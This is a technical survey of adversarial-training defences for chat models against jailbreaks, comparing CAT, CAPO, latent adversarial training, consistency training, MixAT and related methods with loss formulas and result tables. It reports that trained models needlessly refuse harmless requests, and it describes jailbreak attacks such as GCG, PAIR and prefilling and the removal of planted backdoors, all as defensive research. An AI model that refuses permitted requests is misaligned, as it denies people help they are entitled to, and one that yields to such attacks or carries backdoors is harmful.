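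Each training example has a harmful prompt with embeddings x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. With the model held fixed, CAT takes ten steps of projected gradient ascent on log p(ŷ | x + δ), using the sign of the gradient. It limits the L2 norm of each token's perturbation separately, ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, whereas Miyato's group and FreeLB had limited the norm of the perturbation to the whole text.

Training then minimises

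E[ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(y′ | x′) ]

The first average is over harmful prompts and the second is over ordinary conversations, in which x′ is a request and y′ a good answer. The first term moves the model towards the safe reply, and the second moves it away from the harmful one. The last term keeps the model useful, because without it models can learn to refuse everything. In practice, the first two terms have a weight of 0.5 each and the last has a weight of 1.

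Suppose that under the perturbation the model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.6. The first two terms are then 1.61 and −0.51. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, the terms become 0.11 and −6.91. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it long after the harmful reply had become very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term dominated, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore added cut-offs of 0.5 for the first term and −5 for the second (−7.5 for Llama 2), beyond which each term has almost no effect. The inequality in their printed formula is reversed, so as written it would switch each term off until that term had passed its threshold.

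An alternative second term, −log(1 − p(ŷ | x + δ)), can't fall below zero. R2D2 uses it, but Xhonneux's group could not use it to train a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri's group later used the same term with good results, so other settings may have caused the failure.

CAT takes its harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of such prompts for testing chat models, and pairs each one with the same one-sentence refusal. For every harmful example, it uses seven ordinary conversations from UltraChat. To save memory, it trains only small matrices added to the model's layers, a technique known as LoRA.

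The radius ε was a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. For the two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the main text gives 0.1, but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT.

### CAPO, the preference-based variant

CAPO removes the need for ordinary conversations by comparing the model with its original version. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities, and let

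h = log[ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. Here h measures how much the trained model, under attack, has shifted its preference towards the safe reply compared with the original model on the clean prompt. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the original model gave the refusal ten times the probability of the harmful reply, the trained model should give it about 74 times the probability (10 · e²) under the perturbation. A larger shift raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting further than necessary.

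This loss is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model to prefer one reply to another. The paper prints a minus sign in front of the loss. That sign belongs in the original DPO loss, but with the squared form it would push h away from its target.

The original model always receives the clean prompt. Training became unstable when the original model received the perturbed prompt too. Miyato's method also takes its reference from the clean input, but that reference is the current model's own prediction.

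### Attack success and usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are automatic attacks that produce text prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, worded to resemble HarmBench's, that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
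|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 69.4 | 97.5 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 67.3 | 65 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 100 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 100 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 54.3 | 100 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 100 |
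| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 56.7 | 99 |
| with R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 61.7 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 95 |

(All figures are percentages. The paper labels the Zephyr model as CAPO, but its text and settings describe CAT.)

CAT cut GCG's success rate on every model, although neither CAT nor CAPO uses text attacks in training. PAIR was harder to stop and still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral. On Phi-3-mini, CAT did not reduce PAIR's success rate, while CAPO reduced it to zero. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, which was trained against it, but PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests (the paper's text gives 40%).

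MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of ten, fell more clearly, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on every model except Llama 2. Chat models thus lose clean accuracy under adversarial training, as image classifiers do.

CAPO needs the perturbation to defend against GCG. Training with its loss but no perturbation lowered GCG's success by one request out of 40 on Gemma and raised it by one on Phi-3-mini. The experiments did not include random noise of the same size, which had been nearly as good as a gradient search for raising accuracy, so how much the search adds is unknown. In one trial on Gemma, a single large step did about as well as ten, lowering GCG's success by 62.5 points compared with 52.5, though usefulness fell slightly more. Image classifiers trained with one step can lose their robustness to stronger attacks, and a test of one attack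 on one model can't rule that out here.

### How usefulness tests can mislead

Safety tests use the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends, but MMLU is usually run without it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU. The model trained with R2D2, for example, answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests. It refused to tell a story when given a plain command but told one when asked politely, because it had learned to refuse the grammatical form of HarmBench's requests as well as their content.

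When Xhonneux's group put 5,700 MMLU questions inside the chat template, R2D2's model refused 308 of them and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The CAT versions of Mistral and Phi-3-mini each refused 20, and the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini refused two. CAT models therefore also refuse harmless questions, though less often than R2D2's model.

### Later re-runs

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, used the public code to retrain models with the two methods. The table gives average attack success over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, again on 40 requests.

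| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | not reported |

CAT's large gains on Zephyr and Mistral, which had little resistance to begin with, held up in the re-run. On the two Llama models, which already refused most attacks, CAT made almost no difference. Against Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests both before and after CAT, whereas Xhonneux's group had reported a fall from 42.5% to 5%. A released CAT version of Llama 2 did about the same in the re-run, at 30%. CAPO's weak result on Mistral may be due to poor settings, because the 2024 paper has a placeholder where Mistral's β should be.

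Zhang's group also proposed giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss in each batch. For CAPO, this cut average attack success on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6% and barely reduced usefulness. On Zephyr, it cut average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

Embedding perturbations have been less successful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *SecPO* (2026) added them to DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B in six configurations. Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for DPO on ordinary text. In one configuration, increasing the steps from five to ten reduced attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but accuracy on a hard version of MMLU fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

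### Perturbing hidden layers

Embeddings are only the first of many vectors that a language model computes for each token. Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors in a hidden layer. If f is the part of the network before that layer and g the part after it, the untargeted version solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

Latent adversarial training uses Mądry's objective but applies the perturbation δ to the network's hidden activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) expected hidden layers to represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. A small perturbation to these layers might then easily trigger a failure that only a very unusual prompt would otherwise cause, and developers would not need to know the prompt. However, no real input can produce some of the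 perturbed states, just as some perturbed embeddings match no word.

The experiments tested the idea on backdoors (also called trojans), which are secret triggers planted in the training data to make a model misbehave. They perturbed layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. On images, hidden-layer perturbations improved the balance between clean accuracy and resistance to unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than input perturbations did. On text classification, the advantage was only about 1%.

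Casper's group planted the same eight backdoors in Llama 2 in two experiments with different datasets. Perturbing a hidden layer removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings in one experiment and worse in the other. In some runs, training on clean data with random, embedding or hidden-layer perturbations strengthened the backdoors. The group found that hidden-layer perturbation was sensitive to the choice of layer and that its radius was hard to interpret. They did not test jailbreaks.

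### Targeted perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted inner search, which looks for a perturbation that raises the probability of a harmful reply and lowers that of a refusal. They then trained the model to prefer the refusal. For jailbreaks, they perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 limit for each, and only at the prompt's token positions. They chose the size of the limit by trial. The re-implementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 and 16 steps, at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.

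A third loss term protects the model's usefulness. This was the ordinary loss on benign conversations for Llama 2, and the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on benign prompts for Llama 3, which generally worked better. The table gives attack success for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

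| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training without perturbations lowered the average success rate over the six attacks from 19.6% to 6.0%. Adding perturbations lowered it to 1.8%, but took nine times as many passes and reduced MMLU accuracy by 2.6 points. An untargeted version defended much less well against prefilling and GCG, which supports giving the search for perturbations a target.

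Attack success rates depend heavily on which grader judges the replies. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama 3 on 8.9% of requests according to one automatic grader and on 54.0% according to HarmBench's grader, though the ranking of the methods was similar under both. Some prompts found by hand still got past the trained model.

For backdoors, Sheshadri's group used five models with planted trigger words. They trained the models with DPO to prefer harmless replies, without knowing the triggers, and perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate reward model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. On one model, replies to prompts containing the trigger scored −7.0 before this training, −1.3 after DPO alone and 2.8 after DPO with latent perturbations. The model trained with perturbations scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the backdoor was much weaker but may not have been gone.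 DPO alone made one of the five backdoors stronger. These results are more consistent than Casper's, probably because the search was for perturbations that produce harmful text in general, which is roughly what the backdoors released.

The third use was unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Zephyr correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations lowered it to 26.9%. But up to 20 rounds of retraining on just two examples of the removed material raised the scores to 63.0% without the perturbations and 55.4% with them. Across all the methods tested, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the methods did not use latent perturbations and 59.9% when they did.

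According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier work of this kind used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 to 200,000 benign ones. The paper's method perturbs hidden layers while training on 66 statements about personality traits and no harmful requests.

### What remains of Miyato's method

These methods descend from the embedding perturbations of 2016 to 2021, and Xhonneux's group cites SMART, ALUM, DeBERTa and TAVAT as forerunners. The closest earlier work that Casper's group cites is a 2023 paper in which Kitada and Iyatomi applied virtual adversarial training to the attention mechanism of small language models.

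| | Virtual adversarial training | CAT | Targeted latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What δ changes | Pixels or embeddings | Embeddings | Embeddings and hidden layers |
| What δ maximises | Divergence from the clean prediction | Probability of a written harmful reply | Preference for a harmful reply over a refusal |
| Limit on δ | One L2 ball per input | One L2 ball per token | One L2 limit per layer |
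| Search | One round of power iteration | 10 gradient steps | Several gradient steps |
| Target under perturbation | The model's own clean prediction | A fixed refusal | A generated refusal |

These methods still alternate between finding a bounded continuous perturbation and training against it. Only Casper's untargeted version keeps the minimax form exactly. In the targeted methods, the search and the training optimise different losses. For example, CAT's perturbation raises the probability of the harmful reply, but the training loss also contains the probability of the refusal. The perturbation therefore need not maximise the training loss, so Danskin's theorem does not apply even in principle.

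CAT and latent adversarial training use a written refusal as the training target instead of a virtual label. If the model already answers a harmful prompt, a virtual label would train it to keep answering. A refusal corrects this mistake, but someone has to supply it, along with the harmful reply that guides the search for a perturbation. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless describes Miyato's objective, as used in ALUM, as a promising direction for large language models.

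The loss terms that protect usefulness still use something like a virtual label. The KL term that Sheshadri's group used for Llama 3 takes the original model's predictions as its target, so it needs no written answers. But it applies only to unperturbed benign prompts, so it preserves the model's behaviour without smoothing it.

### Consistency training

A jailbroken model often refuses the same request when the user makes it plainly. The model's own reply to the plain request is then a good target, so the virtual label becomes useful again. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train on pairs of prompts, a clean one that contains only the request and a wrapped one that contains the same request inside a jailbreak.

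The paper compares two versions of consistency training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced to reduce biased reasoning, generates the model's reply to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the squared distance between the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, at every layer, over the final tokens that the two prompts share.

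BCT's target is a single sampled reply, while Miyato's was the full probability distribution. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version that uses the full distribution for each token as a fixed target. Its cross-entropy loss then differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so it has the same gradient as Miyato's loss for a given altered input.

Consistency training differs in how it alters the prompt. It uses wrapped prompts from a prepared collection, with no norm ball, inner maximisation or gradient search. Among the image methods, it most resembles UDA, which uses realistic distortions.

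Irpan's group kept only the examples in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 per model. The table below gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they trained. The first two columns give attack success on two sets of jailbreaks, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

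| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Replies from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped most jailbreaks but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts in the last column. The researchers added no data to prevent this, as developers normally would. ACT stopped fewer jailbreaks but also caused fewer needless refusals. Training on replies from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave less protection than BCT but fewer needless refusals, so the experiment does not clearly favour using the model's own replies. The evidence for using them was stronger in training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.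 Training on replies from a much older model lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT lowered it only to 89.1%.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a different ranking on five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. BCT lost much of its protection against these attackers, while ACT kept attack success near zero on three of the five models. ACT also defended better against adaptive prompt injection on four models, though neither method held up on one of them, Gemma 4 E4B. ACT's loss covers only about six shared tokens, however long the model's reasoning is, whereas BCT has to train on all of it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM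 Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also builds on Irpan's set-up, with 100 harmful prompts and their jailbroken variants.

Consistency training shares the virtual label's main weakness, since it can't correct the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. Irpan's group had to filter out prompts that the model already answered unsafely, because training on them would have made it consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a result by Africa and Mani that the method can worsen a model's existing misalignment. Miyato's group had suspected a similar effect on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset.

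## Why embedding training protects against real prompts, and how far, 2025–2026

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a chat model on perturbed embeddings that no text can produce, yet the trained model resists harmful prompts made of ordinary tokens. These prompts also change the original request much more than the training perturbations do. CAT shifts each token's embedding by a small fraction of the average embedding length, while GCG appends a string of new tokens and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the whole request. Two papers from one research group offer a theory of why the protection extends beyond the perturbations allowed in training, and later experiments show its limits.

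### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a similar gap for training on real text. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more time and GPU memory to find, so the group worked out how long the suffixes in training need to be.

Their theory replaces the chat model with a small model that learns a linear rule from its prompt. Each prompt has its own hidden vector w and contains N examples, each a vector x of d numbers with a value y = w · x. The model, a single attention layer without softmax, predicts y for a new x. An attacker appends M further examples and shifts the x of each one by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

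Suppose training used m perturbed examples. Fu and colleagues prove that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

d + d²/N + N² · M²/m⁴

Only the last term depends on the attack, and it stays constant if M grows with the square of m. The term is therefore the same when a model trained on 5 perturbed examples faces 25 as when one trained on 10 faces 100. The fourth power of m appears because adversarial training shrinks the model's weights roughly in proportion to 1/m², and the attacker's squared effect on the prediction grows with M² and with the square of the weights.

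The group then trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the success rate rose with √M/m on all five models, where M is the length of the attack suffix and m the length of the training suffix, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% against suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

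The relation was weaker for attacks that the models had not seen in training. For two other suffix attacks, it was significant only on some models. PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. Suffix training therefore also helped against PAIR, but longer suffixes gave no further protection.

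### A bound for embedding perturbations

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added an embedding matrix W to the same small model, so that it reads Wx instead of x. Training now shifts the embeddings of all N examples by up to ε each, while the attacker still shifts the raw inputs of the last M examples, by up to ρ each. Training and attack therefore happen in different spaces, as they do for CAT. The bound on the error under attack is

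A · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B

where A and B are unspecified constants and d is now the length of an embedding. The σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

Fu and Wang's answer to the puzzle is that the bound falls as the training radius ε rises. If W has singular values 2 and 1 and ε is 1, the fraction is 17/2, or 8.5. Doubling ε lowers it to 17/17, or 1. Making the singular values equal also lowers the fraction. With two values of 1.5 and ε at 1, it is about 1.7. The fraction rises if training enlarges all the embeddings, because a fixed ε then matters less. Miyato's group normalised embeddings in 2016 for the same reason.

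Fu and Wang turned the second effect into a regulariser. Their method, ER-CAT, adds to the CAT loss

β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean of the singular values and β is a weight. This term is 0.5 for the values 2 and 1, and zero for two equal values.

### From the small model to a chat model

Neither bound distinguishes a robust model from a useless one. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the prediction for every prompt shrinks towards zero as ε grows. Nobody can attack a model that always answers zero, but it has learned nothing, like a chat model that refuses every request. In the 2025 paper, the bound written out in full is at least four times the average error of always answering zero.

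The small model also differs from a chat model in that it has one layer and predicts a number. Its attacker only wants that number to be wrong, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of reply. Both proofs assume that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. Fu and Wang defend the comparison on the grounds that a language model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication, applied to one-hot vectors. This makes the comparison reasonable for attacks that add or swap tokens, but it gives little evidence about attacks that put the same request in different words.

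The tests of ER-CAT covered six models and six attacks, four that append a suffix and two that work on the whole prompt. The table gives attack success averaged over the six attacks. Usefulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Model | Success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
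| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more useful but slightly less robust than CAT did, and made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust but slightly less useful. It made Gemma slightly worse on both counts, and Llama 3.1 slightly less robust and much less useful. Fu and Wang interpret these results as a better trade-off. However, the weight of the adversarial loss also differed, at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself explain the results on Vicuna and Mistral.

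There is also little evidence for the bound. The main comparison kept ε at 0.05, so it didn't test whether a larger radius protects better. Raising β from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models had no clear effect on robustness or usefulness, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser rescaling the gradients. The regulariser is quick to compute, though, adding 87 to 203 seconds to training runs of about 6 to 16 minutes.

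### MixAT: perturbing rewritten requests

If embedding perturbations cover only the surroundings of a prompt, one remedy is to start from more varied prompts. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, did this by having a language model rewrite harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies. The allowed inputs are

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rewrite of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

so the norm ball sits around a rewritten request instead of the original. Half of the training batches use rewrites and half use the plain requests, and the losses are those of CAT.

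The group also proposed a stricter score, the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. If one attack breaks requests 1 to 4 out of 40 and another breaks requests 5 to 8, each succeeds on 10%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 20%. The table gives this score across seven attacks, along with the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Training | Zephyr 7B, any attack | XSTest | Llama 3 8B, any attack | XSTest | Qwen2.5 14B, any attack | XSTest |
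|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% | not reported | not reported |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

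(The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT on Zephyr.)

Training on embedding perturbations and training on rewrites protect against different attacks. After CAT, which uses embedding perturbations, PAIR still succeeded on 55% of requests against Zephyr, and GCG on 12.5%. After training on rewrites alone, PAIR succeeded on 15% and GCG on 55%. Embedding perturbations seem to stand in for odd token strings that exploit one model's weaknesses, but they don't teach the model to recognise a reworded request.

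On two A100 processors, MixAT took 4 hours to train Zephyr and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes. But MixAT made only 300 updates to CAT's 760, so each update took about one and a half times as long. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix raised the time on a single newer processor from about 2 hours to 16, and the price from about $11 to $80. Regenerating the attacks as the model changes also matters. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them once, against the model before adversarial training, the any-attack score doubled on Zephyr and Llama 3.

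As with CAT, the loss of usefulness shows mainly on MT-Bench. MixAT lowered Llama 3's score there from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU only from 60.8% to 59.1%. Developers can reduce this loss after training by scaling down the small matrices that training added to the model. On Zephyr, scaling them by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness.

### Giving more weight to hard examples

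WARDEN, the reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues, who re-ran CAT and CAPO in 2026, leaves the perturbations as they are. It minimises the largest weighted average that the losses in a batch can have, over all weightings whose KL divergence from equal weights stays within a limit. The weight of example i comes out proportional to

exp(Lᵢ/T)

where Lᵢ is its loss and T depends on the limit. For losses of 1, 1 and 3, the weights are 31%, 31% and 38% at T = 10, and 11%, 11% and 79% at T = 1.

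CAPO's results depend heavily on how T is set. Average attack success on Mistral fell to 20.6% when CAPO solved for T at every batch, but was 36.9% when it learned T gradually and 53.6% when T was fixed, which is worse than CAPO without any reweighting. Setting the limit on the weights too high also hurt, probably because a few examples then dominated each update.

With CAT as the base method on Llama 3 8B, the version that learns T lowered average attack success from 6.3% to zero, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. The version that solves for T kept that share at 100% but lowered attack success only to 4.5%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT stopped three more GCG attacks out of 40. Zhang and colleagues say WARDEN takes an amount of computation comparable to the base methods, which is plausible because the weights need only losses that training has already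 computed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't add attacks that are missing from the training data. Their four attacks also did not include PAIR, which had succeeded on 70% of requests against a version of Llama 3 trained with CAT in the MixAT tests.

### Prompts outside the training set

A model may refuse an elaborate attack string yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation near each prompt, or its prompts may cover too few of the ways people can ask. CAT and related methods address the first problem.

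Hu and colleagues addressed the second with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in text anywhere in a document, so it can write prompts that fit a given reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best and applied CAT's perturbations to those. They set no radius and let the number of steps limit the perturbation, as Li's group had done in its version of FreeLB. The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B.

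| Training | GCG | Many random edits | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Here too, each half of the method works where the other fails. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered, since 16 ineffective prompts per behaviour protected less than a single effective one.

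Hu and colleagues also prove that the robust error on real harmful prompts differs from the error on generated ones by at most 2Bτ, where B is the largest possible loss and τ is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, but the loss they train on is unbounded because they removed CAT's cut-offs. The experiment with more prompts is better evidence for the idea than the theorem.

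### The virtual label under attack

The newest of these methods returns to Miyato's target. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, let the model reply to an attacked prompt and compare it, token by token, with a frozen copy of itself that sees only the plain request. The loss at each token is

KL( prediction on the attacked prompt, prediction on the plain request )

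This is the virtual adversarial loss with its two arguments exchanged and real text attacks in place of δ. Unlike the consistency training of Irpan's group, the method searches for new attacks against the current model in every round, so it has an inner maximisation. For Llama 3, the search makes about 228,000 attempts per round.

Like Irpan's group, Akhondzadeh and colleagues drop requests that the frozen copy answers. On Llama 3, they also tell the copy that the request is harmful.

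One argument against training on written refusals is that the loss covers only one fixed reply. It doesn't measure what the model does after an attack has made it begin a harmful answer, so two models with the same loss could behave differently from there, with one going on to refuse and the other continuing to answer. By contrast, if the KL divergence between the model's distribution over the rest of the reply and its frozen copy's is K, their chances of going on to refuse differ by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points for K = 0.02. This bound ensures a high chance of refusal only if the copy is itself likely to refuse.

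The experiments fit this argument. In 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen2.5 14B produced only 268 different texts, and 99.66% of its replies were the same refusal. When forced to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, that model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text. The model trained by self-distillation often still refused or changed the subject.

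### The same models under later tests

Estimates of robustness have fallen as the tests have become harder. The table gives three groups' measurements of the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. LAT is the targeted latent adversarial training of Sheshadri's group.

| Training | Dékány and colleagues, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, February 2026 | Akhondzadeh and colleagues, October 2026 |
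|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% | not tested |
| LAT | 40% | 94% | 96% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 15% | 77% | not tested |
| DAT | not tested | 36% | 47% |
| Self-distillation | not tested | not tested | 8% |

Dékány's group used 40 requests from HarmBench and a partly different set of attacks, so its column is not directly comparable with the other two. The two 2026 groups used the same 100 requests, automatic grader and five types of attack. DAT's score still rose from 36% to 47% between them, mainly because PAIR succeeded on 38% of requests instead of 8%. The attack with generated prompts, which Hu's group adopted from earlier work by Lüdke and colleagues, accounts for much of the increase since 2025. By itself, it broke LAT on 94% of requests and MixAT on 77%.

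Each new method also looks best in tests run by the group that proposed it, and those tests resemble its training. MixAT's training and evaluation both included persuasive rewrites. The test of self-distillation on Llama 3 used only types of attack that had also supplied training prompts, though for different requests. The 8% is therefore probably optimistic for new types of attack.

Sampling adds to the uncertainty. Dékány and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt. As they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, the average attack success rate barely changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful rose. This matters because an attacker who can repeat a prompt needs only one harmful reply.

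### Refusing harmless requests

The protection comes with many needless refusals. Self-distillation barely changed Qwen2.5 14B's MMLU accuracy, which went from 78.9% to 78.2%, but it cut the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 84.0% to 31.2%. The DAT version answered 50.0%. The self-distilled model refused 64% of requests that used a violent word figuratively or in a similar way, up from 4% for the original model, and 92% of requests for definitions, up from zero. In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate but then gave the commands.

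Models would refuse more often without a term that protects ordinary behaviour. In a one-round test on Llama 3, the self-distilled model answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts with such a term and none without it.

Measurements of the problem vary between papers. The original Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest in tests by Dékány's group, 66% in tests by Hu's and 80% in tests by Akhondzadeh's, presumably because the groups graded partial refusals differently, so scores can be safely compared only within one paper.

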